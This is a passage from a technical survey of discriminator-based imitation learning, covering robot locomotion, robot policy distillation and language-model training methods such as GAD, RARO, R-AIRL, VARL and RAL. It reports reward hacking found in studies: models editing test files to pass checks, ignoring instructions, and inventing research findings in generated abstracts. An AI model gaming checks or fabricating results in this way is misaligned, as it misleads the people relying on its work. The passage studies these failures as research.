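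However, $\Delta$ then refers to the penalised objective, with fixed penalties, and the best policy for that objective may differ from the expert's. The faster rate is therefore not guaranteed for the ordinary shortfall in return, so it doesn't contradict the slower rates in the table.

### Why a learned reward can still help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, in principle, passing data through a reward model can lose information but not add any, and that practising creates no new information about what people want. Yet the best results in fine-tuning large models have come from training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, rather than fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood.

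"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" (Swamy et al., 2025) examines why learning a reward and then applying reinforcement learning can work better than training a policy directly on the same data. It found most support for the explanation that, on some problems, learning to recognise a good answer is easier than learning to produce one. A simple reward can then be learned from little data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The paper studied preference data, such as people's choices between two answers, but the idea carries over to demonstrations.

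A maze with 100 squares and four possible moves has $4^{100}$ deterministic policies. By the formula for cloning whole episodes, about 14,200 demonstrations would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner departs from the expert in at most 1% of episodes. Suppose we know that the expert takes the shortest route to one fixed square and breaks ties by a known rule. That leaves only 100 policies, one for each possible goal, and about 760 demonstrations give the same guarantee. The learner must know the maze or explore it to work out the routes, so practice replaces most of the demonstrations.

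The saving in demonstrations depends on the reward being simpler than the policy. GAIL's theory allows the reward to be any positive function of state and action, so it can encode any policy. GAIL can therefore save demonstrations in this way only if its discriminator network favours simple functions, which none of these theorems shows.

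## Discriminator rewards in robot control

Adversarial imitation requires many trials, which are easy to run in a simulator. Roboticists therefore train legged robots in simulation and copy the finished policy to the real robot. They can usually write a simple reward for the task, such as walking at a given speed, but not for moving naturally. For that, they can use a discriminator that compares the simulated robot's movements with short clips of recorded motion. Its output becomes a style reward, which they add to the task reward.

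### Adversarial Motion Priors

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced this method, Adversarial Motion Priors, for animated characters in a physics simulator. At each step the character receives

$$r_t=w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}(s_t,s_{t+1}).$$

As in GAIfO, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states. For each state, it receives the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, all relative to the character's position and heading. It receives no information about the task, so the same clips can provide a style for walking to a target or dribbling a ball.

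This discriminator outputs a score $y(s,s')$ instead of a probability. Training uses squared error to push the score towards 1 for the clips and −1 for the learner, and the style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-\tfrac14(y-1)^2\bigr).$$

With the best discriminator, this reward equals $1-(1-D^*)^2$, where $D^*$ is the output of GAIL's best discriminator for the same pair. A transition that never occurs in the clips gets a reward of 0, and one that occurs exactly as often in the learner's motion as in the clips gets 0.75. The reward is never negative, so it has the same survival bonus as GAIL's. Peng and colleagues cite a proof that least-squares training minimises the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, but a reward derived from that divergence would be unbounded, so the proof doesn't apply exactly to this reward.

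They weighted the two rewards equally. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move in a given direction at a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. Trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running clips, it learned to walk at about 1 m/s, jog at 2.5 and run at 4.5, although nobody had labelled the clips by speed. Another dataset had clips of people walking and clips of people punching, but none that showed both. The humanoid still learned to walk up to a target and then punch it.

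Motion tracking, an older method, rewards a character for matching the recorded pose at each instant. When Peng and colleagues had characters copy single clips, tracking had a lower average pose error than AMP on 18 of 20 motions. They call the quality comparable, though for running the error was 2.8 cm with tracking and 7.5 cm with AMP. When the clip was a front flip, the character trained with AMP's discriminator stayed upright and shuffled forwards instead of flipping. Tracking can prevent this by ending an episode when the pose strays too far from the clip. AMP cannot use this check because it does not pair each moment of the character's motion with a moment in the clip. For the same reason, it can combine clips and depart from them when the task requires it.

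### When one reward dominates

A humanoid trained only on walking clips kept walking when told to run. It earned 46% of the possible task return, compared with 90% for one trained on clips of all three gaits.

Suppose a convincing walk earns a style reward of 0.75 but a task reward of only 0.2 because it is too slow, while a run unlike anything in the clips earns 0 for style and 1 for the task. If $w$ is the style weight and $1-w$ the task weight, walking earns $0.75w+0.2(1-w)$ and running earns $1-w$, so the character walks whenever $w$ is above 0.516. Near this threshold, a small change in the weight can switch the character between walking and running. No weight produces a natural run, because the clips don't contain one.

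Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot to follow commanded speeds. With the task reward alone, it learned in simulation to move by vibrating its legs with large torques, which they considered too violent to try on the hardware. They then added a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd's movements, weighting style at 0.65 and the task at 0.35. The new policy worked on the robot and changed gait with speed. In simulation it also used less energy than a policy trained with a hand-written style reward of 13 terms.

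Training took 4 billion steps, equivalent to 4.2 years of continuous practice for a physical robot, and ran in 16 hours on one graphics processor. The simulator randomly varied friction, mass and motor strength and occasionally shoved the simulated robot, to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the physical robot.

Designers still choose the reward weights by hand. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 walking clips and gives the style reward a weight of 0.1. Such weights are hard to compare between projects because the task rewards have different scales.

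A fixed weight may also suit one terrain and fail on another. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, trained a simulated humanoid to cross stairs and stepping stones using clips recorded on flat ground. When style made up half of the reward, it imitated the clips well but failed on both terrains. Without a style reward it could cross them, but it moved less like the clips. Their method replaces the weight with a constraint:

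$$\max_\pi V_{\text{style}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge\alpha V^*_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{style}}$ and $V_{\text{task}}$ are the expected style and task returns, $V^*_{\text{task}}$ is the best task return so far, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the policy must keep. Training starts with the task alone to get a first estimate of $V^*_{\text{task}}$. After that, the weight on the task rises when the task return is below $\alpha V^*_{\text{task}}$ and falls when it is above. On a real four-legged robot, Wen and colleagues measured a 14.5% drop in mechanical energy. The designer still has to choose $\alpha$, but it is easier to interpret than a weight.

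Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real pair of humanoid legs with 12 joints. They used the style reward for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping. Estimated success rates ranged from 83% for jumping to 97% for goose-stepping.

They say that this selective use works better than using the style reward everywhere, but their detailed comparison is between goose-stepping with the style reward and jumping without it, so it can't show what the reward contributed to either movement. The style reward was also small, adding at most 0.18 per step for goose-stepping, where one of the task terms had a weight of 25.

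### Changing what the discriminator compares

Natural poses don't guarantee good balance. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator momentum, contact forces and foot contacts instead of poses, and computes the reference movements by trajectory optimisation. Its humanoid withstood 16.7% stronger pushes at an 80% success rate than one trained with AMP, and recovered in 47.9% less time. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses four discriminators, one for each direction of escape, so that it compares a backward dodge only with clips of backward dodges.

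*PDM* avoids the artefacts in converted human recordings by changing the source of the examples. It trains a tracking policy to follow the recording in the simulator, alongside a task policy that learns the task and never receives the recording. The discriminator compares the states that the two policies visit, and its logit is the basis of the task policy's style reward. Both sets of states come from the same simulated robot, so the discriminator can no longer use these artefacts to identify the task policy's states.

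The tests covered 12 clips on three simulated bodies. The discriminator's average logits for its two sources were closer together than AMP's on all 12 clips, but the tracking error was lower on only 7. The improvement was largest on acrobatic clips such as cartwheels. There was little to correct in walking and running because the converted recordings were already within the robot's abilities.

An experiment with noise also shows that imitation isn't necessarily best when the discriminator can't tell the policies apart. The researchers fixed the tracking policy and varied the random noise in its actions. Without noise, the discriminator soon separated the tracking policy from the task policy, much as it does in AMP. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the task policy's, the discriminator's loss was close to the 0.69 of random guessing. But the task policy followed the recording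 most accurately when the tracking policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. Equal noise may simply remove one easy way to tell the policies apart, while making the examples worse.

*PDM* trained a real humanoid robot, 1.5 metres tall, to walk, get up after a fall and perform a forward flip on command. The robot also climbed a 0.56-metre platform without cameras, although the recording it imitated showed a 0.40-metre one. It had trained in simulation on platforms up to 0.8 metres high. These demonstrations were reported without success rates, but they required balance and contact with real surfaces, which simulators reproduce imperfectly.

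With the same simple task rewards, AMP failed at getting up, climbing and flipping in simulation, and in one case the robot propped itself on its head. That comparison may favour the two-policy method, because the researchers used a better-tuned version of AMP only for the 12-clip test. On ordinary walking, where both methods had extra hand-written style terms, AMP worked but used more energy. At 0.5 m/s, its cost of transport (energy per unit of weight and distance) was 3.74, compared with 1.83 for the two-policy method.

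All these discriminators train together with a policy, so each new policy needs a new discriminator and access to the clips. *FMP* (2026) avoids this by training a generative model on the clips once and deriving the style reward from the frozen model.

### A discriminator that ranked positions correctly

A style reward only has to shape movement, because the task reward specifies the goal. In the GAIL experiment in *KlaskTron-IL*, the discriminator provided the whole reward. Klask is a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs from beneath the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Training was stable, but the learner mostly moved to the centre and stayed passive.

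When the researchers changed only the distance between peg and ball in states from expert play, the discriminator ranked the distances perfectly, but its logit fell only from 0.09 to 0.00 (probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50). With GAIL's formula, the reward would drop from 0.739 to 0.693, or about 6%. A discriminator can therefore rank states correctly and still give an almost flat reward, and reinforcement learning has to detect this small difference amid the noise of play.

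The discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% was misleading too. The GAIL policy commanded its top speed of 1 m/s on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's limit was 0.2 m/s. A speed threshold would have separated the two almost perfectly, so the low accuracy can't mean that the policy behaved like the expert. The discriminator was probably too weak, or frozen too often, to use the difference. *KlaskTron-IL* also warns that the speed mismatch makes it hard to tell why the policy failed.

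The policy did better than behavioural cloning in direct play, with a goals ratio of 1.36 against a cloned opponent, but in self-play it moved its peg into its own goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for cloning. These figures come from a single trained GAIL policy, which the researchers never ran on the physical board.

### Distilling vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Distillation trains a student model to behave like a stronger teacher. The teacher usually scores the student's actions, but a company may let others run its model without revealing those scores.

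Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, therefore recorded a fixed set of teacher trajectories and trained a discriminator to tell the teacher from the student. The student had 7 billion parameters and had to put an object on a plate in simulation. The discriminator received only eight joint positions at a time. Over 256 test episodes per policy, the success rates were:

| Policy | Success at any point | Success at the end |
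|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| Student trained with the discriminator | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Student trained with the teacher's scores | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% |

The discriminator's rewards worked almost as well as the teacher's scores, but the student needed 76,800 practice episodes instead of 15,360. That many episodes is acceptable in a simulator but would be very slow with a real robot arm.

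Discriminator accuracy was again a poor measure of the student's progress. In an early version whose discriminator also received the actions, accuracy reached about 99.8%, while the student's success rate stayed at 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator lowered its accuracy to 70–80% without helping the student. Success rose to 68.8% only after Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate, with a discriminator design that had previously achieved nothing. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gain. Success peaked at 42% during training even with random rewards, so a promising training curve is weak evidence of imitation.

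Joint positions don't show where the object is. In one test episode, the arm put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. Because the discriminator scores single moments, it can't distinguish placing from removing if the arm passes through the same positions. Students trained with the teacher's scores also lost many of their successes, so this can't be the only cause. Zhu and Wang did not compare their method with behavioural cloning on the same teacher trajectories, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a discriminator.

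*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with direct correction to train a smaller policy, the student. The teacher is a generative model that learns from the demonstrations while the student trains. It scores the student's actions and also proposes an action for the student to copy in each state the student reaches. When a simulated hand had to rotate an object, the student's success rate stayed above 95% with starting and goal positions that varied 1.5 times as much as in the demonstrations. GAIL's success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with only slight extra variation.

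The quality of the demonstrations still limits the learned reward. On the simulated robot Walker, the method scored 2,618 when the demonstrations had an average return of 2,662, compared with 1,710 for cloning with a diffusion model. When the demonstrations averaged only 265, the method scored 99, while cloning scored 247. Wan and colleagues attribute this result to the learned reward, which provides almost no guidance for exploration when the demonstrations are so poor.

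## Discriminator rewards for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy, and its training examples are demonstrations. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models against a discriminator, mostly to teach them what they don't learn well by copying examples.

### Tokens as actions

In the token-level formulation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment just appends that token to the text, so its dynamics are known and deterministic. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens to a prompt $x$ as

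$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises the logarithm of this probability on example answers from people or from a stronger model. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, so SFT is behavioural cloning.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, so each state has only one possible history. Without discounting, the occupancy measure of a state-action pair is the probability that the model writes that text and then that token. Matching the expert's occupancy measure therefore means matching its distribution of whole answers. SFT would reach the same solution with unlimited examples and a model able to represent the expert, so a discriminator can help only when either condition fails.

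Because each partial answer has only one history, the reward for individual tokens is also ambiguous. If two reward functions give every complete answer the same total, they differ only by potential shaping, with the accumulated difference between them as the potential. Demonstrations can show that one answer is better than another, but not how to divide the reward among its tokens.

Trial and error is easier with language models than in robotics, because a program can generate text from any starting point. Exploring from scratch would still be hopeless, since a model like Llama 3 has 128,000 possible tokens at every step. All the methods below therefore start from a pretrained model that already writes sensible answers, and most add a penalty for moving too far from it.

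### What a discriminator can add

SFT, like all behavioural cloning, suffers from covariate shift, because the model in use continues its own text instead of the expert's. If it writes an unsuitable token once in 1,000 steps, 39% of answers that are 500 tokens long will contain at least one. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, including the bad ones.

A discriminator can also score an answer as a whole. It can therefore detect when a story keeps returning to the same events even though each sentence is likely, a problem that SFT's token-by-token loss reflects only weakly.

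The strongest case for a discriminator is reasoning that the examples don't contain. Modern models often write a reasoning trace $z$ before the answer $a$, while most collections of good answers show only $a$. The probability that SFT should maximise is then

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z\pi(z,a\mid q)$$

for a question $q$, and the sum runs over every trace the model could write. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that computing it is impractical. A discriminator can ignore the trace and score only the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever reasoning led to high-scoring answers more likely.

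The adversarial methods below all use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for the policy step. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, usually also dividing by the standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely. A constant added to every reward cancels out, so these methods avoid the survival bonus that GAIL has in robot tasks. But if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

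### An early case without a discriminator

Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to apply IRL to large language models as an alternative to likelihood training. They built on IQ-Learn, which adds a penalty on the implied reward to behavioural cloning, which for a language model is SFT. Computing the penalty requires the value of the next state, which is the same recorded text with one more token. The method can therefore run on a fixed dataset, but doing so loses the benefit of training on the model's own answers.

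### Generative adversarial distillation

Companies that sell access to a language model usually return its text but not its token probabilities. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, needs only that text. The discriminator is a copy of the student model that outputs a score $D$ for a whole answer. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimising

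$$-\log\sigma\bigl(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the student's reward is $D(y_{\text{student}})$. Both models first go through a warm-up, in which the student learns by SFT and the discriminator learns to separate its answers from the teacher's.

With 200,000 prompts and GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD beat SFT by small margins for all five students on all four test sets. On the main test set, GPT-4o gave a student with 14 billion parameters 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. The GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, which may have influenced the grading. Human evaluation is better evidence. In almost all comparisons, people preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

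Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator first and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept changing. Enlarging the discriminator from 3B to 7B parameters lowered a 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### RARO: comparing pairs of answers

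RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, trains a language model to reason using only example answers. Their derivation gives the same expert-minus-learner gradient as maximum entropy IRL, with answers in place of paths. The discriminator, which they call a critic, is also a language model that reasons before giving a verdict.

Once the policy matches the expert, a critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess, and its random judgments add noise to the policy's reward. RARO's critic instead compares an expert answer with a policy answer and may declare a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ for a tie. If its pick is right with probability $p$, it receives $p$ on average for picking, so a tie is better whenever $p$ is below $\tau_{\text{crit}}$. With $\tau_{\text{crit}}=0.55$, one of the values tested, the critic should pick an answer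 only when its probability of being right is above 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a fixed reward for a tie, so declaring a tie adds less noise than guessing.

One model serves as both policy and critic, and half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of old answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

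| Task | Model | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (mathematics problems) | 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem | 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | not applicable |

On Countdown, RARO came close to the results of training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, but took more training steps. It did not come close on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding one. With a 1.5B model on DeepMath, removing the store of old answers lowered RARO's accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, while removing the tie option instead lowered it to 38.6%. On poetry, RARO's rewards oscillated.

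### R-AIRL: scoring the reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which requires demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. It trains a classifier to distinguish positive traces from negative ones, rather than expert traces from learner traces. The positives are the expert's traces and any learner traces that reach the expert's answer. The negatives are the other learner traces and expert traces with errors added. This labeling makes it harder for the classifier to rely on the expert's writing style.

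Discriminator rewards don't require a separate verifier, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because, for many mathematics problems, a verifier just checks whether the final answer matches a reference.

The reward applies AIRL's formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, to tokens, but the discriminator is an ordinary classifier without the policy term and shaping function that AIRL uses to recover a transferable reward. Fanconi and colleagues scored traces at the last token, at every 15th token or at every token. When they used the best of these three options for each combination of model and dataset, R-AIRL beat SFT in 7 of 9 combinations. Scoring only the last token was usually best. On grade-school arithmetic with a 7B model, SFT solved 70.1% of problems, while R-AIRL solved 85.8% with last-token scores and 38.4% with a score for every token.

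They attribute the failure of denser scores to help to noise from individual misjudged tokens. The policy step may also contribute, because it averages the scores over a trace and gives every token the same credit, so the update doesn't reflect which tokens scored poorly.

The scores for single tokens were more useful for finding mistakes. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the largest drop in reward fell within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The classifier had also trained on corrupted traces, so natural mistakes may be harder to find. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points, though the largest gain came from the model whose accuracy had dropped to 38.4%.

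### VARL: multiplying by a verifier

A verifier checks whether code passes its tests, but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore combine it with a discriminator. Their method, VARL, gives an answer the reward

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1[y\text{ is correct}]\times D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $\phi$ selects the features that the discriminator receives.

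The multiplication limits the choice of reward formula. Wrong answers receive 0, so correct ones must receive more than 0. With $\log D$, which is always negative, the model would get a higher reward by failing the tests. AIRL's formula has the same problem whenever $D$ is below 1/2, and GAIL's is positive but has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which stays between 0 and 1.

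They show that with the best discriminator for each policy, maximising the average of $D$ minimises the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, $\sum(p_E-p_\pi)^2/(p_E+p_\pi)$. But the discriminator is fixed during a policy step, and the calculation used for the earlier reward formulas then gives a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E\,\|\,m)$, where $m$ is the average of the two distributions. The difference matters little here because both divergences are zero only when the two distributions match, and $D$, unlike FAIRL's reward, always rises with the density ratio.

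The product is meant to put correctness first, and any correct answer does earn more than a wrong one, but a less accurate policy can still earn a higher average reward. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.2 on its correct answers earns 0.18, while one that is right half the time with an average of 0.4 earns 0.20.

In bug fixing, VARL raised a 7B model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as human ones. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. In story writing, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The model trained only on a grader's preferences won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

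VARL also helped when the verifier was flawed. In Countdown-Code, the model writes an arithmetic expression into one file and can cheat by editing the test file. Ordinary verifier training after SFT led to cheating in over 96% of answers, even with a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, while VARL's rate was 1%. Imitation alone can't explain VARL's low rate, because 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and a learner that matched them exactly would also cheat 10% of the time.

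Training depends heavily on which features the discriminator receives. When it received whole stories, it relied on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator further, to eight response-level features, which let them identify a length shortcut in the reward.

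Without the verifier, VARL's discriminator taught the model to make small edits but did not improve its accuracy at fixing bugs. Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier than correctness to learn from examples.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, got much better results with a discriminator as the only reward. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), compares with the others as follows:

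| Method | Examples required | Other requirements | What the discriminator scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | A teacher's answers | SFT warm-up | One whole answer |
| RARO | Answers | None | A pair of answers |
| R-AIRL | Answers with reasoning | Comparison of final answers | Tokens of the reasoning |
| VARL | Answers | A verifier | Chosen features of an answer |
| RAL | Answers | Often a judge larger than the generator | One whole answer |

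The discriminator, called the judge, is a separate language model that answers with a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. $D(x,y)$ is the probability it gives to A. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes several reasoning traces and answers for each prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer without receiving the reasoning. The reward is $D(x,y)$, or 0 if the answer is in the wrong format.
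3. GRPO updates the generator, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model.
4. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on the reference answers and the new ones.

After a warm-up, the judge skips its update whenever a running average of its accuracy is above a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, it updates anyway. This rule is meant to stop the judge from becoming too accurate too quickly, though a similar rule was not enough to produce a good Klask player.

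### Tasks with a hidden verifier

Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks where a program can check the answers, and used the checks only for evaluation. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from its SMILES string, a line of text that describes its structure.

In multiplication, a discriminator might replace a verifier because each prompt has one correct answer, which is always the reference. The ideal discriminator gives every wrong answer 0 and the correct one $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the generator's probability of writing it. Since $1/(1+p)$ is never below 1/2, these scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, as a verifier would. Bug fixing is different because a correct program can be written in many ways, and most of them will not resemble the reference.

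| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge times verifier | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, small judge | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.773 (8B) |
| RAL, large judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

The figures for multiplication and SMILES are accuracies. The figures for Countdown-Code are average rewards, in which a readable but wrong answer still gets a reward of 0.2, so 0.878 means the model solved between 85% and 88% of the problems.

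RAL can fairly be called as good as the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where its lead is within the margin of error. Its lead on SMILES is larger than the margin of error. RAL trained for longer, which gives it a slight advantage because the researchers report each model's best result on the evaluation set.

A plausible explanation for the SMILES result is that a judge can still give higher scores to nearly right answers when no answer in a group is correct. If a generator is right one time in ten, this happens in 43% of groups of eight answers, and the verifier then provides no signal. In all three tasks, the judge gave higher scores to answers with smaller errors, and this tendency was stronger with larger judges.

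SFT's near-zero score on multiplication is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. The references contain no working, so SFT trained a 0.6B model to write the product immediately, and the model was evaluated with reasoning turned off. On SMILES, where reasoning seems to matter less, SFT beat everything else by a wide margin. SFT is probably worth trying first when example answers are available.

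The judge's prompts also described what made a reference correct. The Countdown-Code prompt stated that a valid reference uses each number exactly once and reaches the target, and the multiplication prompt described the references as exact products. The judge therefore only had to learn to apply these rules, not discover them from the examples.

### The size of the judge

Larger judges gave better rewards throughout. On Countdown-Code, small judges levelled off or got worse during training. The 14B judge came close to the verifier, and the 32B judge overtook it within 4,000 steps. The generator had 1.7B parameters, so the best judge was almost 19 times its size.

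A larger discriminator had not helped GAD. The difference may be due to RAL's gate, which limits how far a strong judge can get ahead of the policy, or to RAL's longer training. A 32B model may also already be able to check simple arithmetic, in which case the reward would contain information that the example answers don't. A frozen 32B model that graded answers as right or wrong would have been a useful comparison. These factors may also explain why RAL's judge improved correctness on Countdown-Code when VARL's discriminator alone had barely done so.

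### The frozen judge and the oysters

In the next task, which had no correct answer, an 8B generator had to write a plausible research abstract from a prompt that did not name a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were medical or biomedical, so the generator could learn the subject only from its reward.

When a 14B judge trained alongside the generator, nearly all of the generator's abstracts became biomedical. Their variety dropped at first, then returned to about its starting level.

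For comparison, the researchers used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and had it compare each generated abstract with a real one. The generator received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as real. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Each was worded differently, and the subject wasn't biomedical by the researchers' definition.

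A judge that kept training would soon have learned to treat oysters as a sign of a generated abstract. The comparison is imperfect because the two judges were different models with different tasks and kinds of reward. But GAD's frozen discriminator had the same architecture as the one that kept training, and it failed in a similar way.

### Grant abstracts

In the last experiment, a 32B-parameter generator wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles, and the judge had 235B parameters. To keep training stable, the judge also trained on old answers, and a slowly updated copy of the judge computed the rewards.

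Evaluators then received a title, the real abstract and a generated one, and had to pick out the generated one. These are the shares of comparisons in which they chose wrongly, where 50% would be pure guessing:

| Source of the abstract | Biomedical researchers | Average of five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
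| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human evaluators, who had or were studying for doctorates, could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But the untrained generator had already misled them 44% of the time, and RAL's figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The language models' results are much clearer evidence that training changed the abstracts and that detectable differences remained. The commercial models were only prompted, so their low scores are weak evidence of how they would perform after training on the same grants.

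The generator also made up the research in its abstracts, since it received only a title. One abstract described preliminary studies, which never took place, in which a new treatment had helped mice with kidney injuries. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, so rewarding the generator for resembling them also rewards it for inventing findings. As a next step, Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

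They acknowledge that training on the grants was unstable. The share of misled evaluators fell and recovered several times as the generator found features that fooled the current judge and the judge learned to recognise them. They did little tuning for individual tasks and inspected only some of the abstracts by hand. They also consider the judge's size a practical limit, since it can require more compute than the model it trains, although it is only needed during training.

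## How policies exploit a learned reward

A discriminator learns any difference between its two samples, whether or not it matters for the task. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that scores highly, and it can find behaviour that was in neither sample. Reward exploitation is earning a high learned reward in a way that the demonstrations don't support. In one case, a frozen judge rewarded abstracts about oysters.

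A policy can exploit a learned reward for different reasons. The data may contain cues unrelated to the task. The reward may fit new data of the same kind but still fail once a policy optimises it. Training may also continue against a discriminator that no longer changes.

### Small errors in rare places

Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except at one state-action pair, where it gives 10 instead of 0, and that pair accounts for one in every 10,000 training examples. The average error is only 0.001, which would be hard to detect by testing on more data from the same source. But a policy that finds this pair and can keep repeating it receives the mistaken 10 at every step.

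Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best policy's. They prove that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow large regret. The more rarely the data cover situations that a policy could reach, the lower the error must be.

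Optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first but can later do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this geometrically. The learned return and the true return are both weighted sums over the occupancy measure, so each reward has its own uphill direction in the set of valid measures. If the two directions roughly agree, moving uphill on the learned reward also raises the true return. Once the policy reaches the edge of the set, it has to follow the edge to keep raising the learned return, and this new direction may lower the true return.

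The paper derives a rule for stopping optimization before the true return falls. Any such rule needs an assumption about how much the learned and true rewards can differ, because the learned return keeps rising even when the true return starts to fall.

### Irrelevant cues

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. On a task that required lifting a red block, an improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, the score fell to about 30.

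The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in each demonstration. Its output approached 1 on the 100 demonstrations it had trained on but stayed below 1/2 on 25 new ones, so it classified new human demonstrations as the robot's. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the robot's training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the robot from the human.

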